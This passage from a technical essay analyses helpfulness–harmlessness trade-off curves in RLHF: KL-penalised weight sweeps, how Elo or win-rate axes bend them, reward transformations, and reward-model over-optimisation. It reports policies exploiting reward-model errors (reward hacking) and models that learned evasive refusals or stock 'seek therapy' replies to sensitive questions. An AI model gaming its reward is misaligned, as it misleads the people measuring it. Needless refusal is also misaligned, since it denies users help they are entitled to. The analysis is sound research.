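| Refuse | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| Comply | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Half-answer | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.8 |

With random policies, the attainable set is the triangle between these three points, and its front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

When β is 0.1 and the model is trained only for helpfulness, the exponential multiplies the probability of complying by e¹⁰, of half-answering by e³ and of refusing by 1. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the model complies 99.3% of the time and gives a half-answer 0.7% of the time. Its average scores are 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.002 for harmlessness. A model trained only for harmlessness refuses 99.3% of the time and gives a half-answer 0.7% of the time, so its two scores are reversed.

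At equal weights, complying and refusing each have a weighted reward of 0.5 and a half-answer has 0.3, so the multipliers are now e⁵ for the first two and e³ for the half-answer. The half-answer started with eight times the probability of either alternative, so it still has 35% of the total. The average scores are (0.430, 0.430). The chord between the two end models passes through (0.499, 0.499), so the curve has a dent 0.069 deep on each score at the middle model, even though each run reached its exact optimum.

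The two end models each have a KL of 2.24, and the middle model has a KL of 0.47. Choosing between the end models by coin flip would reach the chord, but the resulting mixture has a KL of 1.56. At β = 0.1 and equal weights, its penalty is 0.156 and its penalised score is 0.343. The middle model scores 0.430 before a penalty of 0.047 and 0.382 after it, so training selects the middle model.

The half-answers come from taking a geometric mean. They make up 0.7% of responses in both end models. Compliance makes up 99.3% in one and about 0.005% in the other, so the geometric mean of its two shares is slightly lower than that of half-answers.

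Lee and colleagues define a gap that describes this dent well. For each weight, it is the highest weighted reward that any allowed model can reach without a penalty, minus the weighted reward of the tilted policy. In this example, the gap is 0.005 at the ends and 0.070 in the middle. If it were the same at every weight, the sweep would run parallel to the true front.

The gap shrinks as β falls, and the dent shrinks with it:

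| β | KL of the end models | Middle model | KL of the middle model | Depth of the dent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.24 | (0.430, 0.430) | 0.47 | 0.069 |
| 0.05 | 2.30 | (0.486, 0.486) | 1.27 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 2.30 | (0.500, 0.500) | 1.61 | less than 0.001 |

The middle model trained at β = 0.02 is closer to the reference model than the end models trained at β = 0.1. A developer who accepted that much divergence in the end models could therefore have had a middle model just above the straight line between them.

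Averaging over many prompts doesn't reliably remove this kind of dent, though it can fill a real one. All prompts share the same w and β, so if every prompt resembled the one in the example, the average curve would match that prompt's curve.

### Which way a sweep bends

The direction of the bend depends on the skewness of the rewards, or how lopsided their distribution is. Skewness is positive when the distribution has a long tail of rare high values, and negative when most values are near the top with a tail of low ones.

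If the two scores are independent under the reference model, average helpfulness depends only on w/β, the weight on helpfulness divided by the KL penalty coefficient. Average helpfulness increases with this ratio at a rate equal to the variance of the helpfulness scores. The variance changes at a rate equal to their third central moment, which has the same sign as the skewness. With positive skewness, the gains start slowly and speed up, so a middle model with half the weight on each score gets less than half of each gain and falls below the chord. With negative skewness, the early gains are the largest and the curve bends outward. A normal distribution has no skewness, so the curve is a straight line in the Gaussian case.

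For correlated scores, let T = h + s be a response's total and D = h − s its balance. In a sweep that is symmetric between the two scores, the bend depends on the average of

(T − mean of T) · (D − mean of D)²

A positive value means that lopsided responses tend to have above-average totals, so the sweep has a dent. In the three-response example, complying and refusing each total 1, the half-answer totals 0.6, and the value is 0.064. When training is light, the middle model lies below the chord by roughly this value divided by 16β². At β = 1, the approximation gives 0.0040 and the exact calculation gives 0.0044.

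If the half-answer scores (0.7, 0.7) instead, the value becomes −0.064. The middle model at β = 0.1 then scores (0.693, 0.693), well above the chord at (0.557, 0.557).

The approximation fails for heavy training, when the models have moved far from the reference model. At β = 0.1, it gives the original dent a depth of 0.4, about six times the true depth. At that point, the skewness of the trained models' own responses determines how the rest of the sweep bends. A developer can estimate the initial bend by sampling several responses per prompt from the reference model and scoring them, but the estimate is of little use for predicting a sweep with a small β.

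### Checkpoints along one training run

Some charts, such as Anthropic's 2022 chart for Constitutional AI, draw a line through checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a training run. Checkpoints from one run share the same reward weights but differ in how much training they have had. The line traces the run's path through the attainable set, and most of it can lie well inside the front.

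In the Gaussian illustration, an idealised run tilts the reference model more and more strongly, so its average scores move in a straight line away from the reference model's. With equal weights and β = 1, they go from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25). Both scores rise throughout the run, so the last checkpoint has the highest score on both and the path shows no trade-off.

A run trained only for helpfulness goes from (0, 0) to (1, −0.5), where the first number is helpfulness and the second is harmlessness. Its halfway checkpoint is at (0.5, −0.25). A model trained with equal weights to a KL of 0.5, the same as at the end of this run, reaches (0.5, 0.5), so it matches the checkpoint's helpfulness and is more harmless than the starting model. Someone who read the run's path as a front would wrongly conclude that a compromise has to lower harmlessness, by half a unit for each unit of helpfulness gained.

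Real training runs also trace curved paths. If harmlessness rises early in a run and falls later while helpfulness keeps rising, the path bends outward like a convex front, even though every checkpoint was trained with the same weights on the two objectives.

### Comparing models at equal KL

Using the same β for every method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Lee and colleagues compare a single model, which is given the desired reward weights in its prompt, with methods that train a separate model for each set of weights or for each reward. They note that the same β can restrain the two kinds of model differently. In the extreme case, the single model would ignore the weights in its prompt and learn from each reward at its average weight, which is one half when there are two rewards. Relative to each reward, the penalty would then be twice as strong as it is for a model trained on that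 reward alone.

They therefore also tried dividing β by the number of scores, and their model's fronts improved. But they also multiplied their training software's KL target by that number. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from this larger KL budget, so the experiment can't separate a better trade-off from more movement away from the reference model.

*MAVIS* (2025) presents a method for steering a model's choice of words while it writes, including a way to aim for a chosen maximum KL. The user gradually increases the steering to improve the rewards, then looks for a penalty that keeps them high without exceeding the maximum. A developer running a sweep could similarly adjust β separately for each weight until all the models have about the same KL.

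A fair plot of a sweep should give each model's KL divergence from the reference model and cover several values of β at each weight. The developer can then choose a KL limit, discard the models that exceed it, and draw the upper envelope of the rest. The envelope can include the chords between models, since mixtures of them also stay within the limit. Covering several values of β takes many more training runs. Lee and colleagues report about 102 GPU-hours for eleven runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, so repeating that sweep at four values of β would take about 400 GPU-hours.

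Whether to compare models at equal KL depends on why the developer uses a penalty. If the penalty is there to guard against text that the reward models overrate, it makes sense to hold all the models to the same KL limit. If β reflects how much the developer actually values staying close to the reference model, the middle model in the three-response example is the best choice at equal weights, and the chart should show penalised scores.

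Readers can also use penalised scores to check any published sweep that gives β and the KL of each point. Subtracting β·KL from both training rewards should remove a dent caused by the penalty. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the end models move to (0.770, −0.222) and (−0.222, 0.770), and the middle model moves to (0.382, 0.382). The chord between the end models now passes through (0.274, 0.274), so the middle model lies above it. If a dent too large to be noise remains, the runs may have stopped short of their optima, or the network may be unable to represent the best policies.

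## How scores, win rates and Elo ratings change the shape

Subtracting the KL penalty helps only if both axes show average rewards. Many charts use win rates or Elo ratings instead, and changing the measure on an axis can create or remove a dent in the curve even when the models are the same.

### Rescaling an axis

Multiplying every score on an axis by a positive constant, or adding a constant, keeps straight lines straight, so a point below a chord stays below it. Only the weights need adjusting. For example, if all helpfulness scores double, halving the weight on helpfulness relative to harmlessness selects the same models.

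Other increasing transformations keep the order of the models on each score but can change the shape of the front. Suppose the front is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Squaring every score leaves the ends in place and moves the midpoint from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25), so the front curves inward. Taking square roots instead moves the midpoint to (0.71, 0.71), so the front curves outward. The same models are on the front in all three cases, because a model that beats another on both scores still does so after any increasing transformation.

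An increasing transformation of one axis can straighten any continuous front. Let harmlessness on the front be f(helpfulness), where f is a decreasing function. Replacing each harmlessness score s with −f⁻¹(s), which is minus the helpfulness at which the front reaches s, keeps the scores in the same order and makes the front a straight line. Another increasing transformation can then bend that line either way. Asking whether a front has a dent therefore only makes sense if the distances between scores are meaningful.

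### What comparisons say about distances

Raters usually say which of two responses is better, not by how much. Reward models get their distances from the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 as

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. A difference of 2.2 means that raters prefer response 1 about 90% of the time, and a difference of 4.6 means 99%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. It also moves every policy's average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the shape of a front.

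The Bradley–Terry formula is itself an assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by supposing that each rater adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The result is Bradley–Terry if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, and a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 if they follow a normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model.

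The two formulas agree on which response is better but not on the distances. The table takes the reward difference at a 75% preference as one unit:

| Raters prefer response 1 | Difference under Bradley–Terry | Difference under the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and that the distances between its scores don't have to be correct. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

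A system that samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score on a single reward needs only the order of the scores, but a system that sums two rewards also depends on the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4), taking the square root of every score leaves A and B unchanged and moves C to (0.63, 0.63). The order on each score stays the same, but C now lies above the chord and has the highest sum at equal weights. C can therefore lie in a dent under one reward model and not under another, even if both rank every pair correctly.

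The distances are also hardest to estimate for lopsided comparisons. Raising a preference from 50% to 50.5% adds 0.02 to the Bradley–Terry difference, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 0.70. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close, but the models at the two ends of a trade-off curve are often far apart.

### Which measures put mixtures on the chord

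If a coin flip decides which of two models answers each prompt, the result lies on the chord between the two models' points, provided that both axes measure averages over responses. Such averages include mean reward, the refusal rate, the share of responses that a judge marks as safe, and the win rate against a fixed opponent. The win rate qualifies because it averages each response's probability of beating the opponent's response. The opponent has to be the same for every model on the chart, because these probabilities change with the opponent.

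A measure is concave in the policy if a mixture of policies never scores below the average of its components' scores. If both axes are concave and the developer may use mixtures, the mixtures land on or above the chord, so the measures can't create a dent. If a measure is instead convex, meaning a mixture never scores above that average, mixtures can fall below the chord, and the front then has a dent unless some other policy fills the gap.

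| Measure | Even mixture compared with the chord's midpoint | Possible effect on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, refusal rate, share marked safe, win rate against a fixed opponent | Equal | None |
| Best of N responses, chosen by the plotted score | Equal or higher | Bulge |
| Worst of N responses | Equal or lower | Dent |
| Elo or log-odds against a fixed opponent | Lower for win rates above 50%, higher for win rates below 50% | Either |

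Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Let C(r) be the probability that a single response scores at most r, and let scores run from 0 to r_max. All N responses score at most r with probability C(r)^N, so the expected best score is

r_max − ∫ C(r)^N dr

with the integral running from 0 to r_max. C(r) is linear in the policy and its Nth power is a convex function of it, so the expression as a whole is concave. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, prove this for a wider family of sampling methods. The result covers only the score that chooses the response. If the system picks the most helpful of N responses, the harmlessness of the chosen response needn't be concave.

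Takakura and colleagues also give an example in which the measure changes which model is best. Each response is a number y between 0 and 1, with scores 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². A model that always answers 0.5 gets 0.75 on both scores. A model that spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1 averages 0.67 on both. But if the user samples two answers and keeps the better one on whichever score they care about, the second model averages 0.83 and the first still gets 0.75.

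They found the same pattern with helpfulness and harmlessness in a 7-billion-parameter model, holding the KL divergence near a common target at every weight. The models trained for best-of-four sampling had the better front on best-of-four scores but not on single-response scores.

The worst of N responses matters for safety because a user can ask again. Suppose a system decides whether to refuse or comply by flipping a coin for each answer. The chance that it refuses ten times in a row is about 0.001, but the midpoint of a straight line between always refusing (1) and always complying (0) is 0.5. A trade-off curve that measures safety as "safe on all ten attempts" can therefore fall far below that line, even if the curve for the share of safe answers is straight.

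### A dent made by Elo

Elo ratings come from chess. A player rated D points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a win rate p corresponds to a lead of

D = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A difference in Elo ratings is the log-odds of winning in different units. Suppose model A wins 99% of comparisons against a baseline model on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness, while model B wins 50% on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness.

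| | Win rates (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Elo lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.99, 0.50) | (798, 0) |
| B | (0.50, 0.99) | (0, 798) |
| Coin flip between A and B | (0.745, 0.745) | (186, 186) |
| Midpoint of the chord | (0.745, 0.745) | (399, 399) |

The coin flip is exactly on the chord when plotted in win rates, but 213 points below it on each axis when plotted in Elo. The change of scale alone causes this gap. A separately trained compromise would need to win 91% of comparisons on both measures to reach the Elo chord. One that won 85% on both would be clearly better than the coin flip but would still fall below the Elo chord.

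A stronger opponent reverses the effect. Suppose the new opponent ties with A on helpfulness and with B on harmlessness. If the Elo formula holds, A's win rates are now (0.50, 0.01) and B's are (0.01, 0.50). A coin flip between the two models wins 25.5% of comparisons on each measure, which gives it an Elo of −186. The chord's midpoint is at −399, so the coin flip is now 213 points above the chord. Log-odds are a convex function of the win rate above 50% and a concave one below it, so the choice of opponent determines which way the chart bends.

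The distortion is tiny when the models have similar win rates. With win rates of 60% and 50% instead of 99% and 50%, the dent is 0.4 Elo points deep. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which compares a model trained on principles from the public with one trained on a standard set, reports Elo differences of at most 22 points from its baseline. A 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 53%, so plotting win rates instead of Elo would hardly change the shape of the plot.

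Some Elo scores are not based on win rates. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) converts reward-model scores to Elo at 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, per unit of reward. One of its charts shows the average of such scores over many responses. That average is linear in the policy, so a policy that flips a coin between models A and B lands on the straight line between their points. If A's responses always score 4.6 above the baseline on helpfulness and B's always score the same as the baseline, the coin-flip policy averages 2.3 above it, or 399 Elo points. Human comparisons of the same responses with the baseline's would give it 186 if raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Readers need to know which calculation an "Elo" axis uses before they interpret the curve's shape.

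### The Constitutional AI chart

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, December 2022) compares models trained on human feedback with models trained to be harmless using feedback from an AI that followed written principles. A chart in the paper plots Elo from human comparisons on both axes, and all the models on it have 52 billion parameters. According to the caption, only differences in Elo are meaningful, and points further to the right are later in training.

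Bai and colleagues describe the lines as a rough outline of a Pareto frontier for each model. The lines join checkpoints from single training runs, so they don't show the results that other reward weights would have produced. The Elo scale also makes their curvature harder to interpret, because the ratings come from comparisons among many snapshots of different strength, and the opponents' effects can partly cancel. If the coin flip above faced the weak and the strong opponent equally often, its fitted Elo would be 399, exactly on the chord. Correcting the chart would require knowing which snapshots the raters compared.

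Sampling noise could also easily produce a bend of ten or twenty Elo points in the chart. The raters made 10,274 helpfulness and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so the averages are about 860 and 680 per snapshot. Even if the opponents' ratings were known exactly, the standard error would be roughly 12 or 13 points for a snapshot that wins half its comparisons, and larger for one that wins or loses most of them.

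The instructions to raters also affected the harmlessness axis. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked raters only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. For the 2022 chart, it told them to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. The model trained on human feedback for both goals had learned from the older comparisons, and its harmlessness Elo fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive and that the new instructions penalised this.

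Bai and colleagues also trained a model to predict how people would rate their success, from 0 to 4, at getting a harmful answer. By this measure, the trend reversed, and the same human-feedback model became less harmful as training went on. Because the score is an average over responses, a mixture of two models' responses would fall on the straight line between the two models' points, but the measure differs more in what it counts as harm.

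The chart's main finding is that the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. This ordering doesn't depend on the Elo scale, because it holds under any increasing transformation of either axis. The chart is reasonable evidence that the new method improved on the old one, but it isn't good evidence of whether either method's front was convex or dented.

### Training on transformed rewards

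Transforming each response's reward before training changes the models, whereas changing an axis after training changes only the plot. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2022 that there was "no good reason" to use raw preference scores as the reward, and later work has tested alternatives.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward r with

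log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response that is good enough. Under Bradley–Terry, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that raters prefer the response to the reference. Adding the transformed helpfulness and harmlessness rewards therefore gives the logarithm of the product of two such probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good enough on both measures.

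The transformation stops the two scores from being perfect substitutes. The slope of log σ(r − r_ref) is the probability of losing to the reference, so extra reward adds little once a response nearly always wins. Suppose a response beats the reference 99% of the time on helpfulness and 45% of the time on harmlessness. With equal weights, a small gain in harmlessness reward adds 0.55/0.01, or 55 times, as much to the transformed sum as an equal gain in helpfulness reward, whereas both gains add the same amount to the raw sum. Wang and colleagues compare this 99%/45% response with one that wins 90% of the time on both. Their raw sums are equal, but the transformation raises the balanced response's probability by a factor of 1.8 relative to the other's when the KL weight is 1.

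The transformed sum can also select a response that a raw weighted sum never would. Suppose the centred rewards (r − r_ref) are (4.6, −4.6) for compliance, (−4.6, 4.6) for refusal and (−1, −1) for a partial answer. The partial answer lies below the chord joining the other two, and its raw sum is −2, compared with 0 for each of them. After the transformation, its sum is −2.6 and theirs are −4.6, so the partial answer is selected. But the transformation is almost linear far below the reference, so if the developer sets the references so high that every response falls well short, the transformed sum behaves like the raw one and no longer selects the partial answer.

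Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both measures. The transformed sum won more often at every KL divergence, and its responses had more balanced scores. It also did better in best-of-N sampling and at low KL, where the policy had little chance to exploit errors in the reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to how the rewards are combined.

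This is good evidence that the transformation produces more responses that are acceptable on both measures, which is what it optimises. It is weaker evidence about dents in the trade-off curve, because the raw sum optimised average rewards and the test measured something else. Finding missing compromises would require plotting average helpfulness against average harmlessness for a full sweep of weights, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

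Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) leave out the logarithm and train on σ(r − r_ref) itself in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They call this method Preference as Reward (PAR). The reward is then the modelled win rate against the reference, or the average win rate against several references. The table compares what the three kinds of reward would do in an equally weighted sum, with the raw rewards centred on the references.

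| Probability of beating the reference (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Raw sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.50) | 4.6 | −0.70 | 1.49 |
| (0.91, 0.91) | 4.6 | −0.19 | 1.82 |
| (0.50, 0.01) | −4.6 | −5.30 | 0.51 |
| (0.09, 0.09) | −4.6 | −4.79 | 0.18 |

The two responses in each pair have the same raw sum, and the log-sigmoid scores the balanced one higher in both pairs. The sigmoid scores the balanced response higher when both scores are above the reference, but the lopsided one higher when both are below it. Its slope is nearly zero for very bad responses as well as very good ones, so making an already poor harmlessness score worse barely lowers the combined score. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to avoid extreme failures.

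Fu and colleagues designed PAR to keep a policy from exploiting errors in a single reward model, and it worked well. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each form of the reward for one pass through the data, then compared its responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for length. The model won 70.8% of comparisons when trained with PAR, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid and 0.1% with the raw reward.

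Much of that gain may come from rescaling the reward rather than from the sigmoid's curve. Rescaling the reward to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values so far, gave a win rate of 67.0%. At any moment this rescaling is linear, and shrinking the rewards has the same effect as increasing the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with unshaped rewards. Their further tests on Anthropic's data used only the helpfulness part, so their results don't show how a sum of two sigmoid rewards would trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

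## Optimising and measuring with the same reward model

A chart with average reward on both axes can have the wrong shape if its scores come from the same reward models used in training. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some responses, and training makes those responses more common along with the good ones. The proxy score, which training optimises, therefore tends to rise faster than the gold score, a more trusted score used only for checking. Past some point the gold score levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. This changes the shape of a trade-off curve when the reward models overrate some models in a sweep more than others.

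### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the responses.

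They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d = √KL, and fitted one formula for each method of optimisation:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

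Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the start of training, because its slope is infinite there. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their errors reduced the gold score less. Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

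Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the run early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. If the result also holds for two rewards, two sweeps with different penalties could produce different curves on proxy axes but the same curve on gold axes.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a proxy can fail, and two of them have different effects on a trade-off curve. In the simplest, the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

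Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise in the proxy score has half the variance of the gold score, the gold gain is two-thirds of the proxy gain. This kind of error only shrinks each axis by a constant factor, so it can't create or hide a dent in the curve.

The other failure occurs when training moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The overrating then grows as training continues, so equal steps along the axis no longer represent equal changes in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold scores to this failure.

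### Measurements from 2026

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and had each proxy choose the best of N.

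The highest gold gain a proxy could deliver grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them, while √M explained only 80%. Growth is very slow under either of the first two formulas. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

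Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the gold gain, for independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ:

gold gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL limit and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof combines two bounds. First, a policy that moves by K can raise the average of normally distributed scores by at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, the comparisons give no information about responses that were not compared, so the policy can at best pick the best relevant response among those that were. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant.

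The useful KL limit is therefore about log(pM), and a policy that moves further risks optimising the proxy's errors. In a helpfulness–harmlessness sweep, each reward model has its own limit, but the limits needn't differ much. Tripling the number of comparisons for one goal raises its limit by only log 3, or about 1.1.

A policy that stays close to the reference model can still exploit errors in the proxy reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact model with five possible outputs. One proxy overrates rare, poor outputs. As optimisation against it gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Another proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common. Even a restricted policy with a limited budget can exploit this error, ending with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. The largest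 overrating is 0.9 for both proxies, so the damage depends on which outputs are overrated as well as by how much.

### Why the ends of a sweep tend to be the most inflated

At each end of a sweep, training optimises only one reward model. In the middle it optimises both, so it raises each score less than it would by optimising that score alone.

In the earlier Gaussian illustration with a correlation of −0.65, each end model gains 1 on its own score, while the middle model gains 0.18 on each score at the same β and 0.42 at the same KL. In the best-of-n formula, overrating grows with the square of the gain if the proxy score rises in proportion to d. If overrating grows the same way here, each of the middle model's scores is overrated by about 3% as much as an end model's own score at the same β, and by roughly a sixth as much at the same KL.

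The second reward model can also act as a check. A response that exploits an error in the helpfulness model raises the weighted sum only if a lower harmlessness score doesn't outweigh the gain. At the helpful end of the sweep, harmlessness has no weight, so there is no check. The check also fails in the middle of the sweep if both reward models share an error, such as overrating long answers.

### A false dent and a hidden one

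Suppose a model with proxy score p on an axis has a gold score of p − 0.1p² on that axis. This is the best-of-n formula, with the proxy score proportional to d. The first two rows of the table apply it to a sweep of three models.

| Scores | Helpful end | Middle model | Harmless end | Midpoint of the chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | (6, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 6) | (3, 3) |
| Gold = p − 0.1p² | (2.4, 0) | (1.875, 1.875) | (0, 2.4) | (1.2, 1.2) |
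| Proxy, reverse case | (4, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Gold = p²/4 | (4, 0) | (1.56, 1.56) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

On the proxy scores, the middle model lies 0.5 below the chord on each axis, so the curve bends inward. On the gold scores, the same model lies 0.675 above the chord, so the curve bends outward. The gold score peaks at p = 5, so the end models would have had higher gold scores with less training.

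The problem affects the choice of model as well as the plot. No weighted sum of the proxy scores ranks the middle model first, but a weighted sum of the gold scores does whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.22 and 0.78. A developer who weights the proxy scores equally chooses a model whose gold scores sum to 1.2, although the middle model's sum to 1.875. The reward models' errors cause this worse choice, since adding the gold scores would have selected the middle model.

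Inflation on one axis can be enough. If only the harmlessness score is inflated, the gold points are (6, 0), (2.5, 1.875) and (0, 2.4). At a helpfulness of 2.5, the chord between the two outer points has a harmlessness of 1.4, so the middle model is still above it.

The formula is a simplification because it calculates gold scores from average proxy scores. Gold scores depend on the responses themselves, so two policies with the same average proxy scores can differ in quality. For example, a policy that chooses between the end models by coin flip has proxy scores of (3, 3), for which the formula gives gold scores of (2.1, 2.1). But its gold scores must be the average of the end models' gold scores, which is (1.2, 1.2). The formula can describe separately trained models, but not mixtures of them. It also ignores any effect that training for helpfulness has on the errors in the harmlessness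 score.

In the reverse case, there is a real dent that the proxy scores don't show. Suppose the gold score is p²/4 for a proxy score p between 0 and 4. The reward models then score the extremes correctly and overrate everything between them. The middle model is 0.5 above the chord on proxy scores but 0.44 below it on gold scores.

Partial answers could produce this pattern. An answer about a neighbour's lock might be long enough to score well on helpfulness and contain enough warnings to score well on harmlessness, even if it barely helps an honest user and gives a burglar a useful hint. Heavy training probably makes the false dent more likely, because it inflates the scores at the ends of the curve. After light training, the reward model's errors on ordinary responses matter more and could bend the curve either way.

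### Anthropic's 2022 study of the two goals

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models and in the language models trained with them. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Those seeking help chose the more helpful response, and those trying to provoke harm chose the more harmful one.

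The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons usually gave the higher score to the response that raters found more harmful.

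Reward models trained on these mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data also form a trade-off curve, with accuracy on each goal as the axes. Accuracy averaged over the two goals rose steeply as the data moved away from either extreme, then levelled off for large reward models and peaked near the middle for small ones. On a straight line between the two extremes, average accuracy can't exceed that of the better extreme, so the mixed reward models lie above the line and the curve bends outward. The choice of scale can't explain the bend, because accuracy is an average over comparisons. But policies trained on these reward models could trade the goals off differently.

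Bai and colleagues also tried weighting the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that large reward models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can score each kind by its own standard.

To look for over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues caution that the two reward models may share weaknesses, in which case the gap understates the problem.

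For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL. The researchers explain that a small change to the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. The KL penalty had little to do with this, since its weight was only 0.001. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Earlier in the project, many policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as to seek therapy. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were in the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, and because crowdworkers had picked out the worse response, the models learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful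 reply to a harmful request looks like.

These policies were trained for both goals, yet their harmlessness scores were already inflated, which qualifies the argument about the ends of a sweep. If one goal is much easier to satisfy than the other, the inflation can extend well into the middle of the curve.

The study also reports a reward-model error of the kind that could hide a dent. The researchers wrote two answers to a question about US presidential elections, one admitting ignorance and the other detailed but subtly wrong. The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. The example is weak evidence about a typical sweep, because people wrote both answers and the reward models had learned only from text written by language models.

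### Over-optimising two rewards at once

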